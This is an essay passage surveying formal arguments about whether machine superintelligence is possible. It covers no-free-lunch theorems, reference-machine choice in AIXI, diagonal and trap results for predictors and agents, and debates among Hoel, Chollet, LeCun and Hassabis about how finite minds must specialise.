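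$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

where we keep only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three examples equally well and turns 0 into 9. Altogether $19^{16}$ functions fit, and each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 occurs in equally many of them. Any reason to prefer the answer 0 has to come from outside the examples.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the only known answer is to prefer short programs. In its ideal form this is Solomonoff induction, which treats every program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter ones more weight. AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. They cite signs that large neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction, including a network that learned to predict the output of randomly generated programs. They call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether the bias of real networks extends to all short programs. Their argument also supports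 a slightly weaker claim than their title. It shows that learning requires some bias that does not come from the data, but a better justified bias than the preference for short programs may still exist, even though no one has found one.

### The dogmatic prior

Anyone who weights environments by simplicity has to choose a reference machine. Leike and Hutter found that a bad choice can make AIXI stick to almost any rule as long as the rule's expected reward is above some tiny amount, even if another rule would earn far more.

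In a hypothetical environment, an agent pulls one of two levers each round. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right lever a reward of 1. An agent that tried both would pull the right lever from then on. Leike and Hutter's construction, which has four steps, keeps AIXI pulling the left lever.

1. Choose a policy that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever", and start from ordinary simplicity weights over all computable environments. Call this weighted mixture $\xi$.
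2. Add an environment, $\nu$, that behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
3. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01, and form the new mixture $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Only the ratio of the two weights affects decisions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hell environment has about 99% of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture has the other 1%.
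4. Find a reference machine that produces these weights. One exists, because every computable environment still has some weight. On this machine, the hell environment simply has a very short program.

AIXI cannot learn its way out. As long as it pulls the left lever, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same payments, so nothing it observes counts against $\nu$. Before each pull, it considers what would happen if it chose the right lever. If $\nu$ is correct it gets nothing from then on, and otherwise it gets at most 1, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward possible. Its expected reward from switching is therefore at most

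$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon$$

which is just under 0.01. Experience has taught it to expect about 0.1 from the left lever, so it stays there and never discovers that the other lever pays ten times as much. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell can tie the agent to an arbitrary ideology.

Their theorem holds for any computable policy, as long as the agent has followed the policy so far and expects more than $\varepsilon$ from continuing. If that expectation falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent has little to lose by trying something else and may do so.

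With a few standard assumptions, Leike and Hutter can then move universal intelligence scores almost anywhere. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that rewards in the distant future count for less and less, so that their total is finite. Three results follow, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero:

- If we keep the score's reference machine fixed, we can give AIXI a different machine so that its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any agent could get.
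- If we keep AIXI fixed, we can change the machine behind the score so that AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best agents score at least $1-\varepsilon$. It is enough to give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever.
- For any computable policy, we can choose the machine behind the score so that the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score. Even an agent that does nothing can be almost the most intelligent of all.

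The last of these results bears on whether machines can outperform people. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, then that person would score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some reference machine. Some lookup table would still score higher, but by less than $\varepsilon$, so no AI could outperform that person noticeably on this measure. Under another reference machine, the same person would score near the bottom. A universal intelligence score therefore cannot show whether machines can surpass humans until someone justifies the choice of reference machine.

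Leike and Hutter even construct a case in which all policies tie again. Suppose only the agent's first $m$ actions count, each a choice between 0 and 1. On their reference machine, every program begins with $m$ bits that determine which of these actions to reverse before they reach the environment. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is as good as AIXI. This amounts to a no-free-lunch theorem for universal intelligence. It goes further than the one Legg and Hutter thought possible, since it also covers incomputable agents, but it holds only for a machine built for the purpose. The machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the tie disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

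These results do not support the original argument against superintelligence. That argument depends on weights that make agents score equally on the problems people face, and nobody has suggested that something unseen reverses people's actions at random. But the results do mean that "simpler environments count for more" does not by itself specify which weights to use.

### Attempts to settle the choice of machine

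One common reply is that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This reply works for prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues measure a predictor's loss in bits, and the loss is larger when the predictor gave a lower probability to what happened. A mixture of predictors loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more in total than its best member, where $w$ is that member's weight. If a change of machine makes the best predictor's program 100 bits longer, the limit on this extra loss rises by 100 bits over the whole sequence, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

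The reply fails for action, because an agent's actions determine what it sees. A forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine still sees the rain, but an agent that never pulls the right-hand lever never learns what reward it gives. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does learn to predict the results of the policy it follows. In the example with two levers, it would correctly expect 0.1 from the left one and still get 0.9 less than it could in every round. No invariance theorem prevents this loss, because a wrong belief about an action AIXI never takes can last forever.

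One exception is that AIXI predicts sequences well even with a dogmatic prior if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of a miserable future does not affect it. Leike and Hutter also mention a class of environments where every situation remains within reach, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent looks further ahead as time passes, its results there approach the best possible. Many human tasks are not like this, since people can die, go bankrupt or start wars.

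Even in prediction, the constant can be large compared with the data. For sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of reference machine can produce almost any weights. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the reference machine access to everything the predictor already knows, which they call its "information vantage point". For an AI that works through a computer terminal, this could include the installed software, stored files and the web. A program that needs the text of *Hamlet* can then fetch it with a short command instead of containing the whole play. Programs are short if they are easy to specify using what the predictor already knows, so nobody has to find a language that is simple in an absolute sense.

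They prove that, apart from a small constant, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. If human predictors are computable too, a person could outperform an ideal machine with all of humanity's information by only a negligible amount. Such a machine would need unlimited computing time, so the theorem concerns what is possible in principle. It also does not guarantee accurate predictions or cover action.

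Another reply is that the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are absurd and that we should use a natural one. This is reasonable as far as it goes, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define it by giving each machine a probability according to how easily other machines could simulate it. He looked for a set of probabilities that would stay stable when he repeated the process, and found that no such set exists.

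We could instead require that a natural machine and some familiar one can each simulate the other with a short program, but we would still have to choose the familiar machine, and the requirement would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. According to Leike and Hutter's calculations, a machine with a dogmatic prior for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs at most 7 additional bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

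Some practical tests can avoid the problem if their questions are chosen carefully. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, a set of puzzles such as continuing the letters a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test includes a puzzle only if one answer is much simpler than all the alternatives, so that a modest change of reference machine would not change the right answer. But the C-Test measures only prediction, and the answers a person gives do not change the sequence.

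The remaining reply is that agents can learn suitable weights from experience, as people seem to do. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch argument applies here too. We can treat each past problem as a single example and the function that solved it as its label. If all possible series of problems count equally, the problems solved so far give no information about the next one.

They illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day the creatures are tested on a number, and only those whose function returns the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have functions that return the right answer for those three numbers. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen will pass the test on the fourth day, which is no better than on the first.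 The survivors will do better only if functions such as "return the same number" were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this happened in the history of life, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

Experience can therefore improve a bias that already suits the world, but it cannot supply the initial bias. It also cannot correct a dogmatic prior, which prevents the agent from gathering the evidence it needs. Even seeing someone else pull the right lever would not show AIXI that it can safely do the same, because in the environment its prior weights heavily, only AIXI's own disobedience leads to hell.

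Invariance is therefore the only one of these replies that succeeds, and only for prediction. For agents that act, Leike and Hutter suggest a partial remedy: making the agent explore more than its own expectations recommend. They cite Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent whose average shortfall from the best possible results shrinks towards zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. BayesExp would eventually try the right lever, but it would also try actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet its standard by walking into a trap, because once it is trapped, the best possible results are also poor.

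## Results showing that every agent fails somewhere

The no-free-lunch theorems and the universal intelligence score both depend on how much weight each environment gets. Other theorems take one agent and construct an environment in which it fails, so they hold however the environments are weighted. Someone who doubts that machines could surpass humans might therefore expect these theorems to support that doubt better than the no-free-lunch theorems do.

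### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an early argument of this kind in 1963. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam saw as an attempt to design a universal learning machine.

Suppose a program $p$ predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, and sees each digit after predicting it. We can define a sequence by

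$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$$

We can use the diagonal argument to build a sequence of binary digits that a given prediction program always gets wrong. We run the program on an empty record and write down the opposite of its prediction. We then run it on that digit, write down the opposite of its new prediction, and so on. The sequence is computable because a second program can generate it by running the first and reversing each prediction.

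A predictor that guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last digit gets every digit wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A programmer could add a rule to continue the alternation whenever the last three digits alternate. The improved predictor soon predicts this sequence correctly, but it gets every digit wrong in the sequence that repeats the block 101 forever. Most people and many other programs would spot either pattern quickly.

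Putnam also concluded, as quoted in Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), that for any learning machine, we can build another that learns everything the first one can, as well as the sequence the first one fails to learn. One way is to combine the first machine with a predictor that always outputs that sequence, and to switch between them after each mistake. If either one would eventually stop making mistakes on a given sequence, the combination will too, because it keeps switching until it is using one that makes no more mistakes.

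Therefore, for every predictor there is a better one. If a program could reproduce a person's predictions, some other program would eventually learn every sequence that she can learn and at least one more. That program would outperform her in this sense, but the diagonal argument shows this only in principle, and the program might make more mistakes than she does while learning.

A predictor that makes random choices also fails on some sequences. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that we can estimate the predictor's probabilities and build a sequence by always choosing the digit it is less likely to predict. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

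Solomonoff induction avoids Putnam's argument in its original form, because no program can carry out the method. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg presents it as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to argue that the attempt fails. In practice, the method can only be approximated by computable predictors, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that Putnam's argument applies directly to these.

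### How many sequences a predictor can learn

Putnam's argument produces one failure for each predictor, but Belot shows many more. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it. After the last mistake, the predictor's guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so a finite string of opening digits fixes each learned sequence. A numbered list could include every finite string, but Georg Cantor proved that it could not include every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Every predictor, computable or not, therefore fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it learns. Each predictor also has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite and learns none of the same sequences.

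This standard is strict, so Belot also considers a looser one, which lets a predictor keep making mistakes forever as long as the proportion of mistakes shrinks to zero. By Cantor's method, each predictor now succeeds on as many sequences as it fails on, but Belot uses a different measure of size, by which the set of failures is larger. We can explain this measure as a game in which two players build a sequence, taking turns to add as many digits as they like. The second player wants the predictor to fail. On each turn, she works out what it will guess and adds the opposite digits until at least half of all its guesses so far are wrong. Whatever the first player does, the proportion of mistakes keeps returning to a half or more, so it never shrinks to zero.

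Mathematicians call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the result out of it. The set of sequences on which a predictor succeeds is meagre, so Belot concludes that success is incomparably rarer than failure. He proves similar results for computable predictors that face only computable sequences, and for forecasters who give probabilities instead of definite guesses.

A set of sequences can be rare in this sense and still have probability 1. For example, the second player could also stop the proportion of 1s from settling at one half, by adding 1s on every turn until they make up 90% of the sequence. The sequences in which it does settle at one half are therefore meagre, yet repeated tosses of a fair coin produce such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's results show that a predictor fails on a great many possible sequences, but not how often it will fail on the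 sequences it is given.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

Legg used the diagonal argument to show that a very powerful predictor cannot be simple. The sequence that defeats a predictor $p$ has a short description, consisting of $p$'s own program and a few instructions for reversing its answers. Its complexity is therefore at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than $n$. It follows that

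$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits must therefore contain about a million bits. Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this limit. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and predicts the next digit from those that have matched the sequence so far. It also stores the number of programs that produce digits forever, which it uses to determine how long to wait for slow programs. When $n$ is a million, storing this number takes only about 40 bits more than a million.

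A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs, so the program's length is no obstacle to building such a machine. The obstacles are finding the right bits, since no general procedure can work out the stored number, and running the program in a reasonable time.

The theorem also concerns only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that begins with a million random digits, as long as only 0s follow. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose first $n$ digits some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. For 100 digits, that limit is already about $10^{30}$ steps, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

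But that short predictor is far too slow to use. A fast predictor still fails on some sequence, and that sequence is just as quick to compute, because reversing a predicted digit takes almost no time.

Legg's other theorem shows that any consistent formal system for proving mathematical statements has a complexity limit. For any level above the limit, some predictors learn all sequences up to that level, but we cannot prove this about any particular predictor. If we could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one about such a predictor, and print the predictor. For level $n$, the program needs little more than the number $n$ itself, which takes about 20 bits if $n$ is a million. But the predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits, and a short program cannot print something that complex. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits.

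He infers that research on very general prediction algorithms must eventually become mainly experimental. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted a mathematical guarantee before switching a machine on. But engineers can build and test a program without such a guarantee, and nobody has one for the human brain either.

### Traps

Legg extends his results from predictors to agents, because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. Unlike predictors, agents also face the danger that a single mistake can be permanent.

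Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot turn back, and nothing reveals which door is which. The table gives the average reward per round in each of the two possible environments.

| | Left door is good | Right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent that goes right | 0 | 1 |
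| Agent that tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that goes left with probability $q$ averages $q$ in one environment and $1-q$ in the other. These averages always add up to 1, so no agent can average more than 0.5 in both. Intelligence does not help, because the only useful evidence arrives after the choice, so a superintelligence has the same prospects as a human or a coin toss. If smoke were coming from under one door, an agent that understood smoke would have an advantage, but then the doors would no longer be identical.

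### Doing well in the long run

Because of traps, no agent can do as well in every environment as was possible from the start. Theorists who study asymptotic optimality therefore compare an agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent behind the wrong door passes this test, as BayesExp does in a trap. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) say this oddity seems unavoidable.

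Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards for an agent in a class of environments. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected reward and the best still available shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero in every environment, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. The class they consider is all computable environments that involve no chance.

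They prove that no agent can meet the strong standard if it always takes the same action after the same history. Suppose that pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives none, and that each round's reward counts 1% less than the previous round's. An agent that presses "down" 29 times in a row loses about a quarter of the value of its future rewards, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing this.

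A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on, pressing "down" 28 times in a row earns a reward of 1 for every later press of "down". The agent never presses it often enough to find this out, so it goes on earning at most 0.5 a round when a patient agent would do much better. The agent has to stop exploring to be optimal in the first environment, but then it can't be optimal in the second.

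An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. If it explores in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, it will explore infinitely often, even though exploration becomes ever less likely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea to design an agent called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it decides in each round whether to continue, so it never commits to a long experiment that sacrifices reward. It meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including those involving chance, provided it does not plan further and further ahead over time. Like AIXI, it is incomputable.

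Computable agents that make no random choices fail even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a diagonal argument. From the agent's program, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent would choose and 1 for any other action. The agent receives 0 in every round, although it could have received 1.

An incomputable agent can meet the weak standard if each reward counts a fixed percentage less than the one before. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts as if it were in the first that fits its observations. Now and then it explores at random, in bursts that grow longer over time.

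Some more farsighted agents cannot meet even the weak standard. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent in round 1,000 gives half of its total concern to rewards from round 2,000 onwards, and in round one million it gives half to rewards from round two million onwards. To find out whether an unpromising action eventually brings more reward, the agent would repeatedly have to keep trying it for as long as the agent has already lived. These experiments would sacrifice too much reward for the agent to meet the weak standard.

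Lattimore and Hutter do not think these results rule out artificial general intelligence. They note that we usually care about results within a finite time, and that the environment in their diagonal argument is roughly as complex as the agent it defeats. They also doubt that the world is generally hostile in this way, although an opponent who is also learning might be. If environments have only a finite number of internal states and no randomness, a program with access to random numbers can meet the weak standard.

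It is also doubtful whether anyone should want an agent to meet these standards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, because for any plan it gave up on, there is a computable environment in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent will therefore try whatever can destroy it, and with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever, but Cohen and colleagues report that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave this way even without that assumption.

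One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it. People who avoid such dangerous experiments are not asymptotically optimal, so a machine is not inferior to them just because it isn't either.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In any computable environment, Mentee relies on the mentor less and less and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, so with a human mentor it would eventually match or outperform that person. Mentee is an idealised agent that nobody could run exactly, and if the mentor walks into a trap, Mentee can end up there too. But the guarantee shows that a theorem about all computable environments can count in favour of machines as well as against them.

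### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't involve the long run or any weighting of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other over the class of all computable environments, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

Their proof turns any difference in behaviour into a pair of doors. Suppose someone claims that policy A dominates policy B.

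1. Find a history that both policies could reach and after which they choose different actions. If there is no such history, they always behave in the same way and neither can be better.
2. Construct an environment that begins by returning exactly the observations and rewards in that history.
3. If the agent then takes B's action, give it a reward of 1 in every later round. If it does anything else, give it 0 in every later round.

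B earns more than A in this environment, so A does not dominate B. The environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", since they protect a policy from its rivals.

For example, a chess grandmaster does not dominate a program that resigns on the first move, because the program's buddy environment gives a reward of 1 in every round to any agent that resigns on the first move and 0 to any other agent.

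If the policies make random choices, we can extend the proof by rewarding an action that B takes more often than A. Suppose a person always leaves a burning building, while a random policy leaves or stays with equal probability. In an environment that looks the same but gives a reward of 1 at every later step for staying and 0 for leaving, the person gets 0 and the random policy averages 0.5 per step.

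It follows that no machine dominates humans across all computable environments. But no human dominates a random policy across all of them either, and no adult dominates a newborn baby. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the result counts against human superiority as much as against machine superiority.

However, the theorem does not show that humans and machines are equal. A machine fails to dominate humans whether it does better than them in every environment except one or worse in every environment except one. To rank these machines, we need either a weighted average of performance, which depends on the reference machine, or a smaller class of environments.

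The diagonal argument also applies to both people and machines. If a program could reproduce a person's choices, we could construct an environment that rewards any other choice, just as we can for a machine. If human thought is incomputable, people might escape this argument, but they would still not dominate machines, because Leike and Hutter's theorem covers incomputable policies too.

Shrinking the class of environments can make dominance possible, depending on which ones we remove. Leike and Hutter note that a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so their theorem also holds for much smaller classes than the computable environments. Removing only the most complicated environments is therefore not enough. For the grandmaster to dominate the program that resigns, we would have to remove every environment that favours resigning on the first move. Similarly, the light-bulb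 functions allowed dominance because repeating the first value did better on none of them.

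## The argument that finite minds must specialise

Some people who doubt that superintelligence is possible make an argument from limited resources that does not depend on these theorems. Every brain and computer has finite memory, time and energy, and cannot use the same resources for two skills at once. An agent that tries to be good at everything should therefore lose to agents that specialise. This argument does not assume that all problems count equally, so if it works, it applies to the human environments too.

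### A principle instead of a theorem

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the argument in a July 2017 essay, which he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He describes a "deistic" picture, in which intelligence is a single scale that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something godlike. He prefers an "evolutionary" picture, in which each intelligence is adapted to a small part of the space of all problems and many kinds coexist, as species do.

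Hoel thinks universal intelligence belongs to the first picture, and that even Einstein would score low on it because people are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. But a low score does not follow, because the measure weights problems by simplicity rather than equally.

Hoel cites the no-free-lunch theorem but does not want to depend on it, because it ignores how likely each problem is. He proposes a broader no-free-lunch *principle*, which says that adapting a system to one purpose handicaps it for others, in evolution and engineering as well as in learning. He supports it with the analogy of a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than anything that lives there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack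 of orcas. Such a creature can be defined but could not exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a single brain or network that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.

Hoel also had evidence from AI. Networks trained for one task were notoriously poor at others, and the game researcher Julian Togelius had shown that none of a set of simple game-playing programs did well across a range of computer games. Hoel expected competition to put generalists at a further disadvantage, because they could lose each job to a specialist that had given up its other abilities.

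In his later note, Hoel concedes that individual agents now do well at many tasks without switching between modules as he had described. He expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, but still considers true superintelligence impossible. The new evidence does not refute his principle, partly because he never says how large the handicaps are. If learning to play Go makes a system very slightly worse at poker, the principle holds, but it hardly limits what one system can do.

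The superorganism must also beat the best competitor in every environment, whereas a superintelligence must beat only humans, who are not the best competitors at Go or at factoring numbers. A defender of the analogy could reply that humans specialise too, so the machine would have to beat chess players at chess and surgeons at surgery. That is harder than beating one person at everything, but those experts are all still limited by a human brain.

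### How general people are

The AI researcher François Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) is impossible. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay. Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem, but he also argued that an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He argued that if intelligence depends on a particular body, upbringing and environment, improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more.

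*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) develops this point by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested many people at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, those who did well at one would tend to do well at the others, and we could call the shared factor behind these results general fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and are versatile enough to climb Everest and play basketball, but they are useless in almost all of the universe.

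Chollet thinks human minds are specialised too. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a small number of points on a map. But when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet attributes their success with short routes to the task's overlap with navigation, which humans evolved to do. People can also solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but not in four.

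Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. He sees no reason in advance to treat human learning efficiency as an upper limit, and says that people may build systems that learn more efficiently or over a wider range of tasks. He regards the assumptions built into human minds as a restriction, but also as the source of their ability to learn. For example, a child who expects objects to persist when they are out of sight has less to work out in each new place.

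### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun relied on the same idea in the webcast that started his dispute with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that this makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people "suck" at because they lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves.

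Hassabis replied that generality concerns what a system could learn in principle. Given enough time, memory and data, a general architecture can learn anything computable, and he considered both human brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also thought chess supported his view, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

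LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argue that people have neither. They take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, a person with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

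They are right about the tiny fraction. A table that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ entries, and most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. No brain or computer could hold one, so we cannot use this limit to judge which of them is better at the tasks people care about. Hassabis's point about Turing machines does not help us judge this either. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, regardless of how much it can do in an afternoon.

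Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example is more informative. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good compared with other people, but that programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. They use this to show that human abilities are specialised. It also shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, even in a game to which people devote their lives.

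### Dividing a finite budget

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue more directly from finite resources. If an agent divides a fixed amount of energy $E$ equally among $n$ tasks, each task gets only $E/n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. An agent that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at them. They conclude that strong performance across all computable environments is not feasible, and so reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

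But an agent does not have to divide its energy equally. The weights in the universal intelligence score have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments has 99% of the total weight, and an agent could ignore all the others with little effect on its score. That set may still be far too large for any real machine. People care about only finitely many tasks, though, and a machine's energy budget can grow. A machine with a thousand times the energy of a specialist could use as much energy as the specialist does on each of a thousand tasks.

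Dividing the budget also assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to another. Suppose there are ten tasks, each of which needs 8 units of machinery that all ten could share, such as memory or the ability to plan, and 2 units of its own. Ten specialists would need $10 \times (8+2) = 100$ units. One generalist would need the shared machinery only once, for a total of $8 + 10 \times 2 = 28$ units. With 100 units, a generalist could cover 46 tasks of this kind, or cover the original ten with 9.2 units of special machinery for each instead of 2.

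The generalist has no such advantage if the tasks share nothing, and it can be at a disadvantage if they interfere with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but they warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in a network or pull its training in conflicting directions. In the illustration, suppose the generalist needs 2 extra units for every pair of tasks to keep them from interfering. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, so it needs 90 extra units.

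| | Ten specialists | One generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 8 common units and 2 special units per task | 100 | 28 |
| No common units and 10 special units per task | 100 | 100 |
| 8 common and 2 special units, with interference | 100 | 118 |

More generally, let each task need $c$ common units and $s$ special ones, and let each pair of tasks cost the generalist $d$ extra units. The generalist saves $(n-1)c$ units by sharing and loses $d\,n(n-1)/2$ to interference, so for two or more tasks it is cheaper exactly when

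$$n < \frac{2c}{d}$$

With 8 common units and half a unit of interference per pair of tasks, one generalist needs fewer units than separate specialists for up to 31 tasks, the same number for 32, and more beyond that. For 60 such tasks with 2 special units each, the best choice is ten generalists that handle six tasks each. They need 275 units in total, compared with 600 for sixty specialists. If each task interferes with only a few others, the 32-task limit rises or disappears.

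Specialists may also use fewer resources. If ten customers each want a different task done, ten full copies of the 28-unit generalist use 280 units and the ten specialists use 100. A generalist that switches on only the parts it needs uses 10 units per customer, the same as a specialist. Some AI models do roughly this by sending each query to a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see these models as an admission that specialisation wins. They say that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at protein folding unless it has specialised parts. With that exception, their argument does not rule out a single system that is excellent at both.

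How much real tasks share is an empirical question, and the 2026 paper does not measure it. But it recommends that AI systems first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise, which would be pointless if tasks had little in common. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues also suggest some overlap, since networks designed for photographs could learn from tables about airline delays.

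### What generality costs a predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees with Chollet that no mind works well in every conceivable universe. People would be helpless, for example, if each measurement of the electron's charge had nothing to do with the last one. But in his reply to Chollet, he argues that some methods are more general than others in the actual world, and that the extra generality can take little to achieve.

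He compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be bent. A specialist always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule, an old formula for learning from counts, instead gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. It starts at one half, and after four heads and no tails it reaches 5/6.

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the specialist does only slightly better: Laplace's rule loses on average about 4 bits more over 1,000 flips, by the measure of prediction loss that Ebtekar and colleagues use. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the specialist loses about 1,400 bits more than Laplace's rule. Someone who doesn't know which coin she will get should choose Laplace's rule unless she is very confident that the coin will land heads 73% of the time.

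A person is even more general than Laplace's rule. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction as more general than a person because it can find any pattern that a short program produces.

His example leaves out computing time, which makes Solomonoff induction impossible and gives an argument from limited resources its greatest force. As Yudkowsky notes, the specialist also keeps an important advantage if the first few flips matter most. Someone who has to bet her life on the first flip has no time to learn. Still, the example shows that even if a general method must give something up, it does not follow that it must give up a lot.

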